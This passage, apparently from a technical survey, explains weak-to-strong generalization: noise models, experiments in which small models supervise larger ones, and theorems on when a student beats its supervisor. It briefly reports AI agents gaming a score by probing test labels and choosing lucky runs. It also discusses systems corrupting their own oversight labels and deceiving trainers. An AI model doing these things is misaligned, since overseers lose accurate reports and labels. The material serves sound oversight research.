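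This is partly because a malicious adversary can leave evidence. If the same change appears in the sample with both labels, the adversary must have planted at least one of them, and an algorithm can use that contradiction. Blanc and colleagues also studied algorithms that ignore such contradictions, as many simple counting methods do. For these algorithms, the gap is at most a factor of two. For example, if such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at a rate of 10%, then an efficient learner exists that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 5%.

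Nasty noise also undermines the common safeguard of training several students and keeping the one that does best on held-out labels. The adversary has seen those labels too and can corrupt them to favour a bad student. Blanc and colleagues proved that a learner's chance of success can still be raised efficiently, but they needed a more careful procedure than a test on held-out data.

### Which model fits which supervisor

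Honest human error fits Massart noise best when it comes from difficulty, haste or ambiguity. The reviewer may be wrong more often on some changes than on others, but would be right most of the time if asked repeatedly about any one of them. Misconceptions, like the blind spot for encryption code, do not fit. A company could look for misconceptions by having specialists recheck some of the reviewer's labels for each type of change. If more than half the labels for any type are wrong, guarantees for Massart noise do not apply.

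The agnostic model is usually the right one for a biased model judge. For example, a judge that approves any change with a confident explanation makes the same mistake every time, and a student can learn the pattern. If the judge runs without random sampling, its error rate on each input is either zero or one, so a single mistake violates the Massart bound. The Massart model may still be a fair approximation if the judge's mistakes are so scattered that the student can't find a pattern in them. The judge doesn't choose which changes enter the sample in either case, so the malicious noise model would be too pessimistic.

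The adversarial models are relevant when the system under oversight can influence its own labels. If it can mislead the reviewer about changes of its choice, it has the main power of a nasty adversary, even if other people wrote those changes. If it also writes some of the training examples and can get them mislabeled, the two-rule argument applies directly. If it controls one example in 20 in this way, no guarantee of an error below 5% is possible.

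A system that writes all the code changes has more power than either model allows, because both assume that most examples come from a fixed distribution outside the adversary's control. Systems that also react to being tested raise further problems. The adversarial limits matter only to the extent that a system might try to corrupt its labels, which a capable system does not necessarily do.

### Do worst-case limits say anything about typical cases?

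These results describe the worst case. A theorem that no learner can guarantee success does not show that learners usually fail. Diochnos calls it a weak spot of PAC learning that a guarantee has to cover every distribution, so one artificial distribution is enough to refute it. Similarly, da Cunha and colleagues (2026) say that the weak learners used in boosting may not be so adversarial in many settings of interest.

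Results for particular distributions support the reply. Servedio's survey lists algorithms that, when the data follow a uniform or similarly regular distribution, learn linear threshold rules while tolerating more malicious noise than the general method. Efficient agnostic learning is also possible for more classes of rules under such distributions. These distributions are mathematically convenient, but nobody knows whether the code changes in a company's repository resemble them.

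The reply is strongest against the barrier for Massart boosting. The proof of that barrier needs a pseudorandom true rule, a weak learner designed to be useless, and hard cases that can't be told apart from easy ones. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce all three together.

The limit for malicious noise requires much less, only two rules that both seem plausible and a group of cases on which they differ. The proof uses just two instances, which is artificial, but a type of change that makes up 5% of a real repository can play the same role. If an adversary is present, it will look for such a group, so the worst case is the one to expect.

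Even then, the two-rule argument assumes that only the labels give the student a reason to prefer one rule over the other. A large pretrained model may have another reason, because it has already learned about encryption and unsafe code from other sources. The theorems in this section don't account for this knowledge, so experiments are needed to find out how far it lets a student correct its supervisor's mistakes.

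## Experiments in which weak models supervise stronger ones

Burns and colleagues had small language models supervise larger ones on tasks with known answers to measure how far a pretrained model can use its own knowledge to correct its supervisor's mistakes.

### Three models and a score

For each task, they trained three models:

1. The supervisor is a small pretrained model that they fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labels new examples.
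2. The student is a large pretrained model that they fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels. Its accuracy is an estimate of the best the student could do.

The score for the student is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

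A PGR of zero means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means that it matches its ceiling, the accuracy it would have reached if every label had been correct. In one experiment, AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised a more capable vision model. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images and the student on 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or 42%. A higher PGR does not always mean a more accurate student. A different student had a PGR of 58%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%, but it was right on just 60.7% of images.

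### Results on three kinds of task

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | What the student has to predict | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a text | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
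| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but above 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Reward modelling is the closest of the three to real oversight, because companies train chatbots to produce replies that a reward model scores highly. It also had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve the methods.

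Some changes helped on particular tasks. In chess, the smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught a still larger one. This bootstrapping worked better than a single large step, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. For reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

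### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

The most successful change on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. For each example, the student's training target is

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer, counted as 1 or 0.

Suppose the supervisor gives a code change a 30% chance of being safe, while the student leans towards "safe". Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 30%. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student becomes more confident in its disagreement. The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels had the most influence at the start.

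This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. Burns and colleagues reported in a summary that when a GPT-2-level supervisor trained GPT-4 this way, the student typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For small students, the method was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

The method also uses the share of examples whose correct answer is "yes", which an overseer may not know. Because the researchers had balanced their datasets, they set the cut-off for turning the student's probabilities into answers so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as "yes". For unbalanced tasks, they suggest estimating the share from the supervisor's labels. But random errors in those labels can make rare cases look far more common than they are, as with the reviewer who flagged 14% of changes when only 5% were unsafe.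 Related confidence losses gave poor results on very unbalanced data.

### How closely students copy mistakes

Suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of cases and its student agrees with it on 90%. The supervisor is wrong on 20% of cases and the student disagrees on only 10%, so the student has copied at least half of the supervisor's errors. With ordinary fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task. The confidence loss lowered agreement mainly on the cases the supervisor got wrong.

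Students copied more of their supervisors' mistakes as training went on. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy rose at first but fell long before it had seen every example once. Because no example had been repeated, the student could not have been memorizing individual labels and must have been learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by 15 points over training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Stopping instead when the student best matched held-out weak labels gained only about 5 points.

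Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they have more capacity to fit any pattern. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models from limited data. If so, the students surpassed their supervisors partly because they did not fully learn those errors, even though the training rewarded them for doing so.

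To test whether the kind of mistake matters as well as the number, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the internal features of a language model. Each supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its verdicts exactly. These students hardly improved on their supervisors. The researchers then randomly flipped correct labels until they matched the supervisors' error rate, and students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. The supervisors in the first test resemble the reviewer with the blind spot, while the random flips resemble the mistakes of the careless reviewer. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) proved for linear students that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student still makes after training, and that this cannot be determined from unlabelled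 data alone.

In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to the text of every question, which made it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 5%.

### How the experiments differ from people supervising superhuman models

That test matters because Burns and colleagues expect superhuman models to be good at predicting human judgements. They list several ways in which their experiments differ from the problem they want to solve:

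- Ease of imitation: future models will probably have learned from human text what people tend to think and say. The students in the experiments had no such training in predicting small language models.
- Kinds of error: people may make different mistakes from those of small models.
- Sources of knowledge: the pretraining text contained human answers to similar questions, which may have made the students' knowledge easy to draw out. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to elicit, because no human will have written it down.
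- Future training methods: nobody knows how superhuman models will be built, and they may generalize differently.

Imitation and human answers in the pretraining text could both make the results too optimistic. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses the second problem, because the vision students were pretrained without classification labels.

Burns and colleagues also state what else must be true for weak supervision to make superhuman AI safe. The pretrained model must not already be deceiving its trainers to pursue its own goals. The judgement that the weak labels elicit from the model must also stay accurate when another system is trained to score well on it. They did not test this second condition, and they do not claim these assumptions are true by default.

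### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If its predicted chance of being right is above 80%, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The student was Qwen-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and the supervisor was GPT-2. The table gives accuracy on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA):

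| Model and training labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, all weak labels | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Student, weak labels and confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Student, selective labels | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Student, correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method recovered 65%, 15% and 35% of the performance gap (PGR) on the three tasks. On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student worse than its supervisor, so reinforcing a student's own predictions is risky when nobody has checked how accurate they are.

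The selective method includes such a check, but it needs correct answers to other questions. Lang and colleagues compared the student's answers with the correct ones on a separate dataset and trained the student to predict which questions it would get right. The choice of dataset made little difference, and even commonsense puzzles about pronouns helped with science questions. A company could use old code changes whose faults have since been found, if the student's ability to predict which of its answers are right carries over to new changes.

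### Predicting which weak labels are right

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judged the supervisor's answers instead. Their trust function is a small neural network that reads the supervisor's internal activations after it has answered, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on questions with known answers, applied it to new questions and trained the student only on the labels with the highest scores. The supervisors and students were Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters:

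| | General knowledge (0.6B supervises 14B) | Competition mathematics (1.7B supervises 8B) | Chess puzzles (0.6B supervises 14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 18.9% | 0% |
| Student, weak labels without filtering | 86.0% | 26.0% | 38.1% |
| Student, most trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| Student, correct labels | 87.0% | 27.4% | 39.9% |

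The filtered students did about as well as those trained on the same number of correct labels. But they could already do much of this before training, as the second row shows. On general knowledge, the untrained student would have a PGR of 78%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore used the untrained student's accuracy, instead of the supervisor's, as the baseline for measuring recovery. By this measure, students recovered 87% of the possible gain with unfiltered weak labels and 101% with trusted labels. This baseline can also reveal harm. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

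The filter works partly because most of the labels it keeps are correct, about 98% in general knowledge and 95% in chess. It also changes which cases the student sees, and in chess it favoured easier puzzles. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's answers, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the filtered student's advantage over the student trained on correct labels came from the choice of puzzles. The supervisor's moves that differed from the dataset's answers also helped a little, because many were at least as good.

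A student that learns only from easy cases may still fail on hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training. In code review, a trust function might learn to discard the reviewer's unreliable verdicts on encryption changes. The student would then avoid learning the reviewer's mistake, but it would have no labels to teach it how to judge those changes correctly.

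Trust functions worked on new datasets only when the questions had the same format as those in training. They also read the supervisor's activations, which is impossible with a human reviewer. A company could instead have specialists recheck some of the reviewer's verdicts and train a model to predict which ones the specialists would overturn, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues left noisy human labels to future work. Results varied between model families. In chess, a 13-billion-parameter student from the OLMo 2 family reached 41.5% with trusted labels, compared with 54.5% with correct ones.

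In other recent methods, the weak model provides something other than labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticizes the strong model's answer, and the strong model learns to respond as if it had seen the criticism, even when it hasn't. *Allspark* (2026) describes several methods that transfer the changes training made in a weak model to a stronger one. One of them, Direct-OPD, rewards the strong model for answers that the weak model became more likely to give after reinforcement learning.

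### AI agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) when a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a student with 4 billion. The student had to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The Claude copies reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

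Many of the agents' methods drew on the student's own knowledge. One with a PGR of 93% searched the student's activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. It then gave more weight to examples where this signal agreed with the supervisor's label, and rewarded the student for confident preferences that stayed the same when the two replies were swapped.

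Unlike an overseer, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which depends on the correct labels. Some agents changed their answer on a single test case and inferred the correct label from whether the score rose, while others selected lucky training runs. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods.

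Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. Anthropic reported that, with new settings but no other changes, the best method had a PGR of 94% on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code. The second-best method reached 75% on mathematics but reduced performance on code, where the student's untrained judgement was weaker. One of the agents' methods gave no statistically significant improvement when applied to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

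### Why these gains are not boosting

A boosting algorithm compares its weak rules with correct labels and gives more weight to the examples the rules get wrong. In ordinary weak-to-strong training, the labels come from the weak supervisor, and nobody reweights the examples. The supervisor also doesn't do better than random guessing on every distribution, since a distribution could contain only the questions it gets wrong.

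Trust functions use correct labels, but they direct training towards cases the supervisor probably got right, whereas boosting directs it towards cases that earlier rules got wrong. Bootstrapping proceeds in rounds, as boosting does, but each round trains a larger pretrained model on labels from the previous model.

A student's gain over its supervisor seems to come mostly from what the student already knows. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two language models, taken from different stages of pretraining. A supervisor with about 1 billion parameters taught each version which replies were more helpful or harmless. Early versions failed to surpass their supervisors. Later versions surpassed them, though further pretraining eventually stopped helping. The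 students had the same architecture and the same kind of weak labels, so the difference came from pretraining. Yao and colleagues also found that students gained more when a simple linear classifier could read the correct answer from their activations before the weak training began.

Burns and colleagues found that weak labels can bring out such knowledge even when the student's answers do not show it. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on the activations of the original large student model was 72% accurate. After the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of classifier was 78% accurate, noticeably better than the fine-tuned student's own answers.

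The supervisor may contribute knowledge too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets and found larger gains where the student and supervisor gave less similar answers, after allowing for their accuracy. They attribute this to complementary knowledge, since a supervisor can teach a student only what the student does not already know. Another possible reason is that unfamiliar mistakes are harder for a student to copy. Either way, an overseer would have to know how the supervisor's mistakes relate to the student's, which the supervisor's accuracy alone does not show.

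## Theorems that predict a student better than its supervisor, and their limits

Several theorems give conditions under which a student must improve on its supervisor. Unlike the theorems about random flips, they allow a supervisor who makes the same mistake every time, and restrict the student instead. The student must be unable to express some of the supervisor's mistakes, be forced to treat similar cases alike, or stop training before it has learned everything in the labels.

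### Gain and misfit

The simplest of these theorems comes from *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024). It concerns numerical predictions, such as a risk score for each code change. The supervisor's error is the average squared difference between its scores and the true ones, and the student's error is defined the same way. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's scores and the supervisor's.

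The theorem has two conditions. The class of rules that the student can learn has to contain the true rule. It also has to be convex, which means that every weighted average of two rules in the class belongs to the class too. If training then finds the rule with the smallest misfit,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

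Convexity holds for one common way of fine-tuning, in which the company freezes the large model's internal features and trains only a final layer. That layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The average of two such weighted sums is another weighted sum.

### The proof

Treat each rule as a point in space, and let the squared distance between two points be the average squared difference between their scores. The student's class is then a convex region. The truth T lies inside it, and the supervisor W usually lies outside. Training moves the student to S, the point of the region nearest to W. The proof has four steps:

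1. Because the region is convex, it contains the whole line from S to T.
2. Take a point on that line, a small fraction λ of the way from S to T. Its squared distance from W is |W − S|² − 2λ(W − S)·(T − S) + λ²|T − S|².
3. No point of the region is nearer to W than S is, so this distance is at least |W − S|². It follows that 2(W − S)·(T − S) ≤ λ|T − S|². Since λ can be as small as we like, (W − S)·(T − S) cannot be positive. The angle at S between the directions to W and T is therefore at least 90°.
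4. Expanding the square gives |W − T|² = |W − S|² + |S − T|² − 2(W − S)·(T − S), which is at least |W − S|² + |S − T|².

So the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error. When the angle is exactly 90°, the two are equal by Pythagoras's theorem, as in 0.30 = 0.12 + 0.18.

### Which mistakes the student drops

Suppose that half of all code changes involve encryption, half add a network call, and all four combinations are equally common. The student's score is a constant, plus one amount for encryption, plus another for a network call. The true score has the same form. For three kinds of reviewer, the student with the smallest misfit does as follows:

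| Reviewer's mistake | Reviewer's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point too low on every encryption change | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One point too low on changes with both attributes | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| One point too high on changes with both attributes or neither, one point too low on the rest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The student copies the low score for encryption in full because it can represent that mistake exactly, but it drops the mistake in the last row entirely because it can't represent any part of it.

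A more flexible student is more likely to be able to express the true rule, but it can also express more of the supervisor's mistakes. A student that can express every rule has a misfit of zero, so the theorem guarantees no gain. Charikar and colleagues attribute a strong model's advantage to the features it learns in pretraining, in which the true rule takes a simple form. The theorem guarantees a gain if the supervisor's mistakes do not also take a simple form in those features.

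A company could measure the misfit without correct scores, by comparing the student's scores with the reviewer's on new changes. It would also know whether its training method makes the class convex. It would need correct scores for a sample of changes to find out whether the class contains the truth. It could then train the final layer on some of those changes and see how small the error is on the rest.

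### When the class lacks the truth or is not convex

If the student cannot represent the true score, the misfit can measure how much worse the student is than its supervisor. Suppose the true score adds a point for changes with both attributes or neither and subtracts a point for the others, as in the last row of the table, and a reviewer scores every change correctly. The student cannot learn this pattern, so its misfit and error are both 1, while the reviewer's error is zero. Charikar and colleagues found this in an experiment where they swapped the roles so that the better model supervised the worse one. The misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost.

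They also proved a version of the theorem for a class whose best rule only comes close to the truth. If that rule has an error of ε, the bound grows by a term of order √ε. An ε of 0.01 therefore adds on the order of 0.1, nearly as much as the 0.12 that the misfit subtracted. Two further terms account for the limited number of weak labels. They shrink with the fourth root of that number, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

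In tests on three datasets of molecular properties, the gain was close to the misfit. For one of these datasets, Charikar and colleagues trained eight students, each with a different supervisor, and ranked them by the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student with the lowest value, 0.90, was the best of the eight, but its true error was 1.07, so the inequality did not hold there without the extra terms. The ranking also required the supervisors' true errors, which an overseer would have to estimate from correct labels.

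Without convexity, the student can be far worse than its supervisor. Suppose the true score is always 0, and the student must score every change 0 or score every change 1. A supervisor that scores every change 0.6 has an error of 0.36. The student chooses 1, because 1 is closer to 0.6 than 0 is. Its misfit is 0.16, so the formula would give an error of at most 0.20, but its actual error is 1. If the student could choose any score between 0 and 1, it would choose 0.6 and match the supervisor's error.

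Rules that answer only "safe" or "unsafe" also fail to form a convex class, because the average of the two answers is neither one. Fine-tuning all the layers of a network generally breaks convexity too, since a single network of the same size usually can't compute the average of two networks' outputs. Charikar and colleagues nevertheless found roughly the same relation between misfit and gain in experiments with non-convex classes.

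### Versions for classifiers

Language models usually learn to classify by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes giving the right answer a low probability. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the projection proof to cross-entropy and many other losses. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also went beyond squared loss, under the same convexity assumption.

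For cross-entropy, Mulgund and Pabbaraju had to change the training objective. Ordinary training mainly penalizes a student for giving a low probability to answers where the supervisor gives a high one, while their objective mainly penalizes it for giving a high probability where the supervisor gives a low one. Because classifiers seldom form a convex class, Mulgund and Pabbaraju also trained a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the strong model's features. This adds to the bound an error term that vanishes as k grows, and in their experiments about 100 classifiers were enough for the gain to follow the misfit.

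A student can have a lower cross-entropy than its supervisor without making fewer mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is 99% confident in every verdict and wrong on 20% of cases, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.93. A student that returns the same verdicts with 80% confidence has a cross-entropy of 0.50. The student is better calibrated, but a company that acts on its verdicts makes as many mistakes as before.

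Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both conditions on the student's class. Their inequality concerns averages over many random training runs and includes an explicit extra term. For squared error it reads

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + 2 × √(student's error) × √D.

If the supervisor were trained many times, D would be the average squared distance between the student and the average of all the supervisor versions that could have led to this particular student. In the running example, with errors of 0.30 and 0.18 and a misfit of 0.12, the extra term is as large as the misfit once D reaches 0.02.

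Xu and colleagues proved that in one kind of regression D approaches zero as the student grows, while the misfit does not. The student then acts like an average of many supervisors. Averaging removes mistakes that vary from one training run to the next, but not a blind spot that every run shares. A company could approximate the average by retraining a small supervisor model several times, but it cannot do the same with a human reviewer.

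### Correct labels that outvote wrong ones

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the gain to how similar cases are connected. Their theorems cover yes-or-no questions directly and do not need a convex class. In their analysis, a student can surpass its supervisor by answering correctly where the supervisor's label was wrong (pseudolabel correction) or where the supervisor gave no label (coverage expansion).

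Each case has a neighbourhood of similar cases, such as the paraphrases of a sentence. We can draw this as a graph, with a line between any two neighbours. The table shows four small groups of code changes, all of them unsafe, with a dash for each line. No lines lead out of a group. The student must give neighbours the same answer, and it picks the answer that fits the most labels:

| Reviewer's labels | Student's answer for the group | Student's mistakes |
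|---|---|---|
| unsafe – safe – unsafe | unsafe | 0 |
| unsafe – no label – unsafe | unsafe | 0 |
| safe – unsafe – safe | safe | 3 |
| safe – safe – safe | safe | 3 |

Correct labels outvote a wrong label they surround and fill in a missing one. But wrong labels can also outvote a correct one, and the student then does worse than the reviewer, who was right about one of the three. If a whole group has wrong labels, it contains no correct label to outvote them. The reviewer with the blind spot produces such groups if the neighbours of encryption changes are all encryption changes.

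Expansion measures how well the graph connects the wrongly labelled cases to the correctly labelled ones. For two sets of cases A and B, the graph has (c, q)-expansion if every part U of B that makes up more than a share q of B satisfies

share of A that has a neighbour in U > c × share of B that lies in U.

For pseudolabel correction, A contains the wrongly labelled cases and B the correctly labelled ones. If c is 0.8 and the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled cases, more than 72% of the wrongly labelled cases have a neighbour that the student gets right. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, it must also get these cases right, despite their wrong labels. The condition only has to hold for sets that some student in the class could produce, so it is much weaker than a condition on all sets.

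Suppose the supervisor mislabels a share α of the cases with a given true answer. For a student that always answers neighbours alike, Lang and colleagues prove, under some conditions on c, q and the fit to the labels, that

true error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5c).

If α is 20%, c is 0.8 and the student disagrees with 18% of the labels, its true error is at most 14%. Without expansion, the same disagreement would allow an error of up to 38%. A perfect student disagrees with 20% of the labels, so the bound can show that it beats its supervisor only if c is above 2/3.

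Real students sometimes give neighbouring cases different answers, so Lang and colleagues proved a version in which the student only needs to give most cases the same answer as most of their neighbours. This version requires a stronger form of expansion in the graph, one that does not depend on a few unusual links.

### Testing expansion on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews, with a very crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. To find neighbours, the researchers had language models paraphrase the reviews. The student's errors are the worst of five training runs:

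| True answer | Measured expansion (c) | Supervisor's error | Student's error on labelled reviews | Student's error on unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones, where expansion was lower. It did much better than guessing on the unlabelled reviews of both kinds.

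The student's features matter as much as the graph. A classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then match every label and learn nothing about other reviews.

The company could easily check whether a student treats neighbours alike without having correct labels. It could rewrite code changes in equivalent ways, such as by renaming variables, and see whether the verdict stays the same. To measure expansion, it would need correct labels and a way to produce neighbours in the right group. Lang and colleagues proved that a finite sample is enough for a reliable estimate in principle, but finding the least connected set is computationally intractable. They trained students on different samples and took the lowest value they found, so the true expansion may be lower.

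This theory may also fit code less well than film reviews. Paraphrasing a review rarely turns praise into criticism, but changing one character can make a safe program unsafe. If the safe and unsafe versions count as neighbours, a student that gives both the same label must be wrong about one of them.

### A limit at the square of the supervisor's error

The theorems so far give conditions for a gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also proves a limit on how large the gain can be. It studies two-layer networks in which the first layer computes fixed random features and only the second layer learns. The student has more features than the supervisor but no pretraining. It learns from the supervisor's scores and stops training early. The paper shows that the difference in size alone can make the student better than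 the supervisor. But if we scale the true scores so that their average square is 1, the student's error cannot fall below the order of the supervisor's error squared. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of about 0.01.

A calculation shows where the square comes from when the true scores consist of a single pattern. Suppose the supervisor is the best rule of its size and has an error of 0.1. The error of a best fit is perpendicular to the fit, so the supervisor's scores consist of 0.9 times the true pattern plus an unrelated part with an average square of 0.09. The missing tenth of the pattern contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the unrelated part contributes the other 0.09. A student can drop the unrelated part, but it is trained only to match the supervisor's scores, which contain just 0.9 of the pattern, so its error cannot fall below 0.01.

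Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, showed in October that a student can reach this limit if it stops at the right time. In their model, each pattern has its own learning speed ψ, and after time t the student has learned a share 1 − exp(−ψt) of whatever the supervisor's scores contain of it. Suppose the true pattern has speed 1 and the unrelated part has speed 0.01:

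| Training time | Share of the supervisor's true pattern learned | Share of the unrelated part learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 0.011 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.024 |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.099 |

A student that stops training at time 5 has about a ninth of its supervisor's error, while one that trains 100 times as long has nearly as much error as its supervisor.

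Oliveira and Paquette's result covers a very large student and a target made of one pattern. It assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which their simulations support. If each instance has 100 attributes and the supervisor has 1,000 features, the supervisor's error on the simplest kind of pattern is on the order of 0.1 and the student's is on the order of 0.01. When the target combines several patterns, training may need to stop at a different time for each, and the student's error can then be larger than the square of the supervisor's. When the target is too complex for the supervisor, the student can reduce the error only by a constant factor. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) found that students of a related kind can also make error fall faster as resources increase.

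Squaring an error helps little when the supervisor is poor, since an error of 0.9 only falls to 0.81. But this limit applies to squared error, and the share of correct verdicts can improve far more. Suppose the supervisor's scores contain only 1% of the true pattern, and positive scores mean "safe". A student that keeps only that 1% has a squared error of 0.98, but its scores always have the right sign, so all its verdicts are correct. Wu and Sahai (2025) studied a classification model in which the supervisor's labels are close to random guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either learns to classify almost perfectly or does no better than guessing.

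In a real system, the company could estimate the supervisor's error from a sample of correct answers. If it trains only a final layer, it could also calculate the learning speeds from the student's features without any labels. But the right stopping time depends on which patterns make up the truth, which is what the student is supposed to learn.

### When more weak labels remove the gain

Training for too long is also a danger outside random feature models. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* that if a student has unlimited weak labels and fits them perfectly, its performance converges to its supervisor's. More generally, the difference between their errors is at most on the order of the square root of the disagreement between student and supervisor.

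For squared error, the triangle inequality gives exact limits, because the square roots of the two errors can differ by at most the square root of the misfit. For a supervisor with an error of 0.30, these are:

| Misfit | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible student error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

These limits hold for any student and any supervisor. The assumptions of Charikar and colleagues lower the highest possible error in the last row from 0.80 to 0.18. If a company cannot confirm those assumptions, a large misfit does not show whether the student has become much better or much worse than its supervisor. A small misfit on new cases does show that the student is about as good as its supervisor.

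*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, September 2026) shows that a shortage of weak labels can be enough to make a student outperform its supervisor. In the main example, the supervisor and the student are linear rules of the same size, trained in the same way. The student's training does not stop early, and nothing in it discourages a close fit.

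Suppose each rule has 1,000 adjustable weights. With 1,000 or more labelled examples, normally only the supervisor's own rule matches all its scores. With fewer examples, many rules match, and training picks the one whose weights are smallest overall. This rule disagrees with the supervisor on some new cases, and it loses part of the supervisor's noise and part of its knowledge.

Zeinalpour and Najafi calculated when a student outperforms its supervisor by losing more of the supervisor's noise than its knowledge. With too few labels, the student learns too little, and with too many, it learns the supervisor's noise too. The range of label counts that works depends on how noisy the supervisor's training data were and how much the inputs vary in different directions. For some values of these two factors, the range splits in two, and the student does worse than its supervisor in the gap.

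They then gave the student more random features than the supervisor. Whichever was scarcer, labels or features, now determined how much of the supervisor's error the student filtered out. They also cite large experiments with language models in which adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

A company controls how many weak labels it uses, so it could train several students, each on a different number of labels. It would still need some correct answers to find out which student is best.

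### Why rewriting the labels is not enough

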